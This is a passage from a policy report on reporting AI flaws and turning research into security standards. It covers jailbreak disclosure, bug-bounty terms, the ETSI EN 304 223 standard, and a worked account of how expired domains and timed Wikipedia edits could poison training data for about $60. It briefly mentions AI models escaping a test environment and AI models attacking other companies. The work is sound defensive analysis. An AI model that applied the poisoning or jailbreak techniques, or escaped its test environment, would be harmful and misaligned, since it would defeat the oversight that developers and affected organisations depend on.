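When a flaw affects several vendors, the finder can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre has arranged fixes and embargoes between vendors since 1988, and no vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). This puts pressure on slow vendors, since the flaw will become public whether or not a fix is ready. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues as evidence that disclosure makes companies release fixes much sooner.

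### Why AI flaws do not fit the procedure

A vendor can usually reproduce an ordinary software flaw by following the finder's instructions, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works in one run out of 20, a developer who tries it ten times may never see it work.

chance that the developer never sees it work = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

chance that an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99

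If a jailbreak works on about 5% of tries, a developer would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work even once. The developer would probably close the report as unconfirmed, although a patient attacker is almost certain to succeed. A useful report therefore includes how often the finder tried the attack, how often it worked, the exact version of the model, and the product the finder used to reach it. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

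Repairs are also harder to define. An engineer can correct the link filter that EchoLeak got past, but no single line of code causes a jailbreak. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter to make the attack succeed less often. Even if the attack then fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%, and a reworded version might work as well as the original did. Google has said that such fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong approach to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both may be right, because a developer that blocks one class still has to deal with the others.

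Many attacks also work on several companies' models, as the red-teaming contest showed. Someone who finds one and wants to warn everyone might have to contact a dozen organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that filling in the forms could take a day or more (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

A shared flaw also makes it unclear when an embargo should end. If five developers have fixed it and a sixth has not, publishing the details puts the sixth developer's users at risk. For models that anyone can download, a fix may never reach all the copies in use.

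### What counts as a flaw?

Companies do not agree on which AI problems people should report to them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common types of AI flaw.

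| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Companies clearly prefer reports about familiar security problems, such as one customer reading another's data, though the numbers are small. Eight companies excluded AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the behaviour could not be reproduced. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason to ignore someone who gets a chatbot to swear, but not someone who gets instructions for a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

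At least 20 companies revised their terms for AI flaws in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025. But in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

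### What became of the 2025 proposals

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by more than 30 AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected developer. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the form borrows from software security to help recipients reproduce flaws and decide which to handle first. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly. Longpre described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West" in a press account republished by MIT Media Lab as *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

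The report form has made the most progress. Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source online version, on 1 July 2026. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form refers people with such material to the authorities, because even possessing it as evidence can be illegal. Other reporters must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. They can then choose which developers, databases and coordination centres receive the report.

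The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but few of these organisations have started using FLARE-AI. At launch, the system was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few recipients. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that it sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process, a more generous description than Zhu and colleagues give of their own tool. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

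Legal protection has advanced less evenly. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Among the companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws, 67% offered one, compared with 18% of those whose policies did not. Researchers had reason to want such promises, since AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which summarises an earlier study of seven developers.

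HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for other companies, launched a safe harbour specifically for AI research in January 2026, according to *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). HackerOne's customers can choose whether to adopt it, and HackerOne says it covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A researcher who wants to test one jailbreak on six companies' models would therefore need promises from all six.

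A company's promise also cannot change the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the US Copyright Office and the Department of Justice confirmed a gap in legal protection for AI research, but this did not create an exemption. Some researchers may still risk liability under anti-hacking law or the copyright rules against bypassing technical locks.

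Nobody has yet built the shared system at full scale, though some developers have adopted parts of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to exchange information about flaws. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

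### When finders have to keep quiet

Anthropic treats some jailbreaks very differently from others. Anyone can report one that gets its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, but the reporting programme does not pay. Finders may tell other developers and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly caused access to the model to be suspended over an alleged jailbreak, days after the model's launch.

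Anthropic and OpenAI pay rewards for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply to take part and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose even resolved flaws without its consent. One argument for such secrecy is that a jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on another. But the agreements don't clearly allow researchers to warn other developers, who would need to fix their models before anyone could safely publish the details.

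Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend agreements that keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. After a fix or a set period, researchers could also describe their work in general terms, still without the details an attacker needs most. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both have a stake in such agreements.

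### Who hears about a flaw, and who has to respond?

MITRE ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, are all channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, but they serve different purposes. ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues methods of attacking AI systems and collects incident reports. The AI Incident Database records many kinds of harm, most of it unrelated to security.

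| Channel | Who reports | What is public | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own programme | Researchers and users | Depends on the programme's terms | The developer, on its own terms |
| CVE system and CERT/CC | Researchers and vendors | The flaw, usually after a fix | No one, but a vendor that ignores a report risks publication |
| AI Incident Database | Journalists, users and researchers | The incident records | No one |
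| MITRE ATLAS | Organisations and researchers | Attack methods, but not every report | No one |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Little, including how much members share | Members, as far as they have agreed to |
| CISA | Organisations that have had a security incident | Nothing automatically | CISA can coordinate, but the vendor has to make the repair |
| Government testing institutes, such as CAISI | Mainly their own staff | The results they choose to publish | The developer, usually under a voluntary agreement |

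Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but most reporting channels are voluntary. Public databases are useful for research, but an entry in one does not oblige a developer to act. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum can fix their own models, but outsiders cannot tell how many warnings they exchange.

People who find a flaw may not know where to send it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that many AI researchers were unaware of the available channels, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. MITRE ATLAS's form had 53 fields, while OpenAI's form for security flaws had seven. A long form gives the recipient more information but makes the reporter more likely to give up.

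The furniture maker's clerk would probably never use any of these forms. If she refuses a strange payment without reporting it, the company loses nothing, but its software supplier never learns that an attack got past the filter. A button on the approval screen could send the supplier the invoice and the agent's log, as long as it first removed confidential details.

### Why companies keep quiet

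A company that reports an incident helps others more than itself. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face helped Anthropic discover its own incidents, and helped the companies that Anthropic's models had attacked. OpenAI gained much less and received bad publicity.

Companies may also fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. A developer might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report. This may explain xAI's silence, but an understaffed safety team would also explain it. Developers also compete on their reputation for safety, so those that grade the severity of the reports they receive have a reason to grade them low.

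American aviation solved part of this problem by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish mistakes. NASA, which does not regulate aviation, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. It removes names before passing on what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. This encourages people to report near misses that nobody else would know about.

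Legal protection does not ensure that people report incidents, as US health care shows. Under a 2005 US law, reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations generally cannot be used in lawsuits. Yet in 2012, the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients in a national sample. Staff often did not think an event was one they should report. AI companies would probably have the same problem, because they don't agree on what counts as a flaw.

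Aviation's solution would need changes to work for AI. A pilot mainly fears a penalty from the regulator, which can promise not to impose one. An AI company fears lawsuits and lost customers, and its employees may fear the company. A law could keep incident reports out of court, but people harmed by an AI system might then lose evidence they need. One compromise would protect the report but leave the original logs available to a court.

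### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their dispute with the company is over what staff may tell people outside it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

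Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for communicating with METR, the non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

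The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have shared something OpenAI's rules prohibited. Judging whether the dismissals were fair would require knowing the wording of the rules, what each researcher shared, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. METR's account of what it received from Korbak would help in judging his case.

Other employees don't know those details when they decide what to tell an outside evaluator. If they are unsure which messages are allowed, their safest choice is to say less, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. The company could reduce this risk by agreeing with each evaluator in advance what staff may share and who settles doubtful cases. It could also let evaluators report to the board if they think someone is withholding information.

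### What the Paris Call promises

A month later, on 9 November 2026, OpenAI and other companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security organised by French President Emmanuel Macron. The text, which Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits policy makers, researchers and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". It calls rapid alert systems essential and says they should build on existing arrangements for responding to cyber incidents.

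The declaration's detailed wording is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. The sharing could be between companies, between governments, or between the two. They also see value in exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration does not specify how quickly anyone must send an alert, who would receive it, or what the recipient must do.

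Governments make a firmer promise to whistleblowers. They commit to offering secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could help someone in a position like Korbak's, but the commitment applies to policy makers, not employers. Developers acknowledge only that their internal governance must include reporting lines that protect researchers. The government channels also might not cover an ordinary security flaw in an office assistant, because it might not count as a systemic risk.

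Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power. Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc lists six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China appear on neither list. But Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so its other members can still warn them about a shared flaw.

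## How does a research finding become a standard?

A report of a flaw may get one product repaired. To change how hundreds of companies build and run AI systems, someone has to put the lesson into a document they all follow. Researchers rarely write such documents. Their findings pass through agencies, committees and votes, a process that can take years and tends to omit part of the finding.

### The usual route

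A finding typically goes through these steps, though some overlap and committees can skip some:

1. Researchers publish a finding, such as an attack that works or a safeguard that people ignore.
2. Other teams repeat the work on different systems or with different people.
3. Experts agree on a name and a definition, so that everyone means the same thing by "data poisoning".
4. A government agency or an industry group turns the finding into guidance.
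5. A committee drafts numbered provisions and decides which say "shall" and which say "should".
6. Outsiders comment on the draft, and the committee decides which comments to accept.
7. The members of the standards body vote.
8. The body publishes the standard, and in Europe national bodies then adopt it.
9. The body revises the standard when it is out of date. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, reviews its standards at least every five years.

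The later steps don't depend on the second step, so a committee can write a provision about an attack that one team has demonstrated once, or about a safeguard that nobody has tested in a workplace.

### Who writes the text, and who votes?

Several bodies write standards or guidance on AI security. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues' *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review the UK government commissioned from Queen's University Belfast, lists nine relevant groups at seven organisations. Five bodies show how much their arrangements differ. IEC is ISO's counterpart for electrical technology, and CEN and CENELEC are the European equivalents of ISO and IEC. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community of software security specialists.

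| Body | Who writes the text | Who decides | What it costs to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Experts nominated by national standards bodies | National bodies, with one vote each | Time and travel, and in some countries a fee |
| CEN-CENELEC | Experts nominated by European national bodies | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | Time and travel, and in some countries a fee |
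| ETSI | Companies, universities and public bodies that join as members | The committee for a technical specification, national bodies for a European Standard | Membership fee, time and travel |
| NIST | NIST staff and invited co-authors | NIST | Comments are free |
| OWASP | Volunteers | Project leaders, sometimes after a vote | Time |

The formal bodies aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any significant group. It does not have to be unanimous. A draft ISO standard passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 28 countries vote, all of them participating members, and 20 are in favour, the draft has 71% support but fails because the eight votes against make up 29%. A minority of just over a quarter can therefore block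 a text, which gives drafters a reason to turn a disputed requirement ("shall") into a recommendation ("should").

Time is usually the main expense. Suppose an expert spends four hours a week on a standard for two years, at €80 an hour, and travels to four meetings at €1,500 each:

time = 4 hours × 45 weeks × 2 years = 360 hours

cost = 360 × €80 + 4 × €1,500 = €34,800

These figures are invented, but they show why large suppliers can send someone to every meeting while the furniture maker cannot send anyone. Academics have a different problem, since universities tend to reward papers more than committee work. The EU has paid some experts' costs through a programme called StandICT.eu, but this funding does not make committee work count for more in an academic career.

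### How a British code became a European Standard

ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, began as government guidance. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with the support of agencies from 18 countries. The guidelines were advice and had no numbered requirements that an auditor could check.

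Martinez del Rincon and colleagues then gathered evidence for the UK government. They searched about 18,000 publications and analysed 415, of which 323 were academic papers. They found plenty of research on attacks and defences, but few if any of the papers contained specific recommendations, and none tested a defence in real use. About 60% of the papers on attacks assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. Documents from standards bodies covered more of a system's life but were based on qualitative analysis instead of experiments. A committee therefore had to either turn experimental results into advice itself or use advice that had not been tested.

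| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments publish joint guidelines |
| 15 May 2024 | The UK asks for views on a draft code |
| 31 January 2025 | The UK publishes its Code of Practice |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards bodies consult and vote |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
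| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to publish the standard and withdraw conflicting ones |

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was voluntary, but its introduction described it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI. The government also submitted an implementation guide to ETSI and promised to update its code to match the standard ETSI published. In January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, that update was still to come.

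ETSI took less than three months to turn the code into a technical specification, which suggests that the UK had settled most of the content beforehand. The standard still contains some of the British text. According to its definition of end-users, the group exists because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations" on developers and others, a phrase that makes sense only to someone who knows about the UK's code.

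ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says that hundreds of organisations and government departments, from more than 20 countries, commented on the two British-led documents that preceded the standard, and that the national bodies of over 30 European countries took part in the final stage. ETSI is promoting its own standard, but this is unusually broad participation for a document on AI security. But wide consultation does not guarantee careful reading. The standard's confusing definition of "affected entities" got through a three-month consultation across Europe.

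### What the standard cites

The 25 references that EN 304 223 lists for background reading are laws, other standards, and guidance from governments and companies such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI. None is an individual research paper. Eleven of the standard's 13 principles begin with their own short list of references, and ten of those lists include OWASP's AI Exchange, an online guide written by volunteers.

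The drafters may still have drawn on research, because the AI Exchange and other guides summarise it. But a reader who doubts a provision cannot look up the experiment behind it, or find out whether there was one. The references are attached to whole principles, so the reader also cannot tell which document supports which provision.

The standard cites the first edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which has 2023 in its number but came out in January 2024. Vassilev and colleagues published the next edition in March 2025, a month before ETSI's technical specification and nine months before the European Standard. The new edition updated the material on generative AI and added AI agents, according to Vassilev's slides. Nobody has to read these references to comply, so citing the old edition does not make any provision wrong. But it suggests that nobody checked the list again during those nine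 months, or that changing it did not seem worth the trouble.

### A $60 attack and a clause about records

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get harmful examples into a training set. Earlier research had mostly assumed that this was possible. The paper studies ten datasets made up of web addresses and labels or captions. Anyone training a model downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after someone compiled the list.

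Some of the websites have since closed, and anyone can buy their expired domain names. The new owner can put a different image at the old address, and everyone who later downloads the dataset will receive it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of about 400 million. An earlier study had shown that changing 0.01% of a dataset could be enough for some attacks, but its attacker could also rewrite the captions, which the owner of an expired domain cannot do.

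Carlini and colleagues also found a way to poison training data through Wikipedia, which many developers use in the form of regular snapshots. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The program that made the English snapshots copied articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of articles, although limits on rapid editing would probably have prevented edits on that scale. They did not edit Wikipedia themselves.

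The researchers recommended cryptographic hashes for the expired domains. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. If the dataset includes the hash of each original image, the downloading program can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. Two older ones already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each of those datasets checked them, so few people used the defence. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested collecting articles in random order, or holding back new edits until moderators have had time to remove the bad ones.

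Provision 5.2.4-2.1 of ETSI's standard addresses the same danger. Developers should record at least the source of their training data, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time they obtained it, so that they can find out whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data.

### Did the paper lead to the clause?

No document that explains the clause names the paper. The principle containing the clause refers to five guides, from OWASP, the World Economic Forum and IBM, the NCSC, Cisco and the UK's data protection regulator. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) shows that the recommendation was already in the UK's code, so it originated in Britain before ETSI's committee took over the text.

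The paper is also missing from the references of the government's literature review. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues may still have read it, because they listed only the works they cited, which excluded most of the papers they analysed. But they may have missed it, because their search of academic work concentrated on leading journals and conferences up to December 2023. The paper had been online for more than a year when it appeared at a major security conference in May 2024.

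NIST's 2023 taxonomy is a more promising connection. It describes the attack through expired domains and suggests hashes as a remedy. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both the taxonomy and the poisoning paper. ETSI cites the taxonomy under its principle on analysing threats, not the one on documentation. The finding may have reached the British drafters through the taxonomy or through conversation, or it may not have reached them. Recording where data came from is an old recommendation. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed that dataset creators state how and when they collected their data.

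The paper's influence is therefore plausible but unproven. The drafting notes and the replies to comments could settle the question, if the UK government or ETSI published them.

### What the clause keeps and what it loses

Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain on 3 March and replaces its photographs. One developer downloaded them on 20 February and another on 10 March. When someone reports the attack in June, the developer with the February copy can rule it out, and the other knows which images to remove. Without the download dates, neither could tell whether their copy was affected. The clause captures an important part of the finding, that the same web address can return different content at different times.

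| | Carlini and colleagues' proposal | ETSI's provision 5.2.4-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep altered data out of the training set | Find out later whether altered data got in |
| Content replaced at an old address | Compare hashes and discard what does not match | Record the address and the date |
| Edits timed to a snapshot | Take articles in random order, or delay new edits | Record the source and the date |
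| Main cost | Loss of harmless images that have changed | Record-keeping |

The clause does not stop the attack, and the record helps only if somebody discovers and reports the attack. The clause also works poorly for Wikipedia, because a malicious edit might last 20 minutes on the first of the month and the developer might download the snapshot on the 15th. The download date doesn't help unless the developer also records which snapshot it was. Elsewhere, the standard has a firm rule on hashes, but it covers only the parts of a finished model that a developer makes available to others.

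The drafters may have had good reasons to leave out hashes for training data. Carlini and colleagues tested hashes on a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed harmlessly, for example through resizing by a website. A developer who rejected every mismatch would have discarded 62% of the available images. A "shall" would have been hard to defend, but the standard could have recommended checking hashes where a dataset already provides them, which would have taken little effort.

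The clause also omits the attack's price, which may be the most persuasive part of the paper. A developer who reads the clause learns that public data might be poisoned, but not that someone could have done it for $60.

### How long it took to stop forced password changes

Password research, for example, produced a finding about people that eventually became a firm rule. For decades, organisations made staff change their passwords every few months so that a stolen password would soon stop working.

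Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). They studied old passwords from more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords every three months. Many people had altered their old password only slightly, such as by increasing a number at the end. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five tries. An attacker who also had a stolen copy of the encrypted password file could work out 41% of the new passwords within about three seconds each.

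The finding needed other people to promote it. British government security experts advised against forced password changes in 2015. A year later, Lorrie Cranor, who studies how people use security tools and was then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, described the North Carolina study in a widely read article. In June 2017, NIST changed its guidelines to say that organisations should not require periodic changes, but shall require a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. NIST explained that people who expect to change a password soon tend to choose a weaker one and then alter it in predictable ways, which is very close to what Zhang and colleagues had measured.

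In 2025, NIST replaced "should not" with "shall not", 15 years after the study and 26 years after Adams and Sasse reported that employees could not cope with so many changing passwords. The payment card industry's security standard still requires password changes every 90 days in some systems that rely on a password alone, unless the company continuously assesses the security of the account.

This precedent is encouraging because a standards body accepted evidence about ordinary behaviour and reversed a rule that many security departments took for granted. But it was an easy case in some respects. The new rule saved organisations work, and passwords hardly changed between 2010 and 2017, so a study from 2010 was still relevant in 2017. Acting on a finding about how people supervise AI agents might require expensive new screens or more staff, and the agents will have changed long before 15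 years have passed.

### Where the time goes

Consultation and voting account for little of the delay. At ETSI they took three months, while almost two years passed between the poisoning paper and the UK's code. Much of the time is spent getting a finding noticed. Vassilev found more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to July 2024, or about 260 a month. No committee can read that many, so its members rely on reviews and guides, which take time to write and have cut-off dates. The British review stopped at the end of 2023, so it was almost two years out of date when ETSI adopted the standard.

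Someone also has to turn the result into an instruction. Carlini and colleagues made this easier than most researchers do by proposing defences, measuring what one of them would cost and writing code for it. A paper that reports only an attack success rate gives a drafter much less to work with.

Existing rules also slow the adoption of new findings. Companies build these rules into contracts, software settings and audits, and an employee may have to justify dropping a familiar control but rarely has to justify keeping it. That probably helped forced password changes persist despite the evidence against them.

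Some delay is useful. If a standard had quickly required one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke, companies would have had to pay for something that a skilled attacker could get past. But delay helps only if someone retests the idea in the meantime, and nothing in the formal procedure ensures that anyone will.

### NIST's faster routes

NIST can publish guidance without a vote. In February 2026, its AI centre started a programme to develop standards for AI agents (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The programme supports industry-led standards, helps develop open protocols that let agents work together, and funds research on agents' security and identity. NIST also looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines, which industry groups can use as a starting point.

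The programme began by requesting comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity by 2 April. NIST then planned meetings on barriers to adoption in finance, health care and education. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told its clients that those who took part early might shape the standards before they affected purchasing rules and supervision. Pillsbury helps clients write such comments, so it has reason to stress the opportunity, but the advice is sensible. It also suggests that organisations with law firms advising them are the ones likely to respond within a few weeks. By October, the work on identity had produced a set of design principles on NIST's blog (Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, 2026), which is still some way from a standard.

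NIST is also revising its taxonomy. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, which concentrates on attacks against agents. Its five authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice AI company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute. The draft is based on a literature review and conversations with experts, and anyone can comment on it until 18 December. A new index gives attacks on agents their own entries, so that other documents can refer to a particular attack instead of the whole report. If ETSI used such references, readers could trace a provision at least as far as the taxonomy.

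The draft also makes it harder to agree on shared terms, because it uses "SI system", short for "super intelligence", where ETSI and ISO use "AI system". It does so because the White House wants everyone to use this name for AI, as Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a reader could think the taxonomy does not apply to an ordinary office assistant.

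The quickest recent example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity and contacting affected organisations. Many of the practices adapt established advice on responding to cyber incidents, but no one could have tested in under three months whether they prevent such escapes.

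Even NIST works more slowly when more people take part. More than 400 people attended its one-day workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and it published the workshop report in November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). It still plans to update its guidelines on incident response.

### Is faster better?

A mistake in a list of attacks does little harm and can be corrected quickly. NIST posted a corrected version of its 2025 taxonomy within weeks and noted a further error in June. A mistake in a requirement can do more harm, because thousands of organisations may spend money on meeting the requirement and auditors will check that they do. Such a mistake can last as long as the requirement for forced password changes did.

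In June 2026, OWASP set up a research council to turn academic work on agents into usable defences faster than the usual standards process allows. Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that the council will sponsor doctoral research and try to match academic plans to what practitioners need. This could shorten the longest step, getting a finding into a form that others can use. But volunteers with time to spare may not represent the people who will have to follow the advice. About 29 practitioners voted on OWASP's 2026 list of risks, and OWASP's guides strongly influence ETSI's standard, so a small group can affect a document that more than 30 countries adopt.

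Wide participation does not make up for weak evidence. A national standards body can judge whether a provision is clear and affordable for companies in its country, but voting can't establish whether people read approval requests. That takes an experiment, and ETSI's procedure does not include one. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues recommended testing proposed frameworks in practice and updating standards continuously as research develops. NIST (2026) has since supported the second recommendation with a mathematical proof, which it presents as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems' security instead of relying on a fixed set of protections.

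A standards body could move quickly and still limit the damage from mistakes by publishing new measures as recommendations, then making them requirements only after someone has tested them in real organisations. NIST's password guidelines moved from "should not" to "shall not" in this way, but that took eight years, which is too slow for AI. Each provision could also include a short note giving the finding behind it, the conditions of the experiment and a review date. For provision 5.2.4-2.1, the drafters would explain in the note whether they had the $60 attack in mind and why they left out hashes. A developer could then decide whether keeping records was enough for its own data.

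## Do current standards cover the human gaps, and do they improve security?

ETSI's AI security standard at least mentions most of the human and organisational problems described so far. Companies that follow it must train their staff, publish a way to report flaws and test their systems. But an auditor may not be able to tell good training or supervision from bad. No one has shown that companies following an AI security standard suffer fewer successful attacks.

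### What an auditor could check

Suppose the furniture maker and its software supplier ask an auditor to check them against the standard. The table lists five provisions on people and organisations. The last two columns give one interpretation of their wording.

| Provision | Strength | What the auditor can check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1: security training includes AI content, which the organisation regularly reviews | shall | Course material, revision dates, attendance | Whether staff behave differently |
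| 5.1.4-1: the system has capabilities that enable human oversight | should | Whether a person can pause, refuse or correct an action | Whether anyone would do so in time |
| 5.1.4-3: where oversight is a risk control, technical measures support it | shall | Whether the measures exist and the company has verified them | How many harmful actions people have to catch |
| 5.2.2-4: the organisation publishes a clear and accessible disclosure policy | shall | The policy, and what happens to a trial report | Whether it covers AI flaws, and how soon someone must reply |
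| 5.2.5-2.1: independent testers with relevant skills do the security testing | should | The contract, the testers' experience, their report | Whether they attacked as a real attacker would |

Training is a firm requirement, although phishing training achieved little in the hospital experiment. The drafters may have chosen "shall" because a course is cheap and easy to check. The most promising part is ETSI's further requirement to tailor the training to each person's role. For example, the furniture maker's clerk can learn to phone the supplier before approving a new account, even though she can't learn to see instructions hidden in an invoice.

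The standard only recommends making oversight possible, which is reasonable because it also covers spam filters, where nobody could approve every decision. If a company relies on oversight to control a risk, however, it must "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures for it. "Verify" could mean showing that the refuse button stops a payment, or showing that clerks press the button when they should. Only the second would reveal a clerk who approves 90% of bad payments. The drafters could settle the meaning by requiring companies to report how many harmful requests people refused in a test.

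Developers are also advised, but not required, to make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for. This recommendation has better experimental support than the training requirement. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused harmful actions more often when the request stated the consequences clearly.

Many AI companies have no public channel for reporting flaws, and the disclosure requirement would fix that. The requirement applies to system operators as well as developers, so the furniture maker would need its own policy. But a company could exclude jailbreaks from its policy and probably still comply, because the requirement doesn't specify which flaws the policy must cover.

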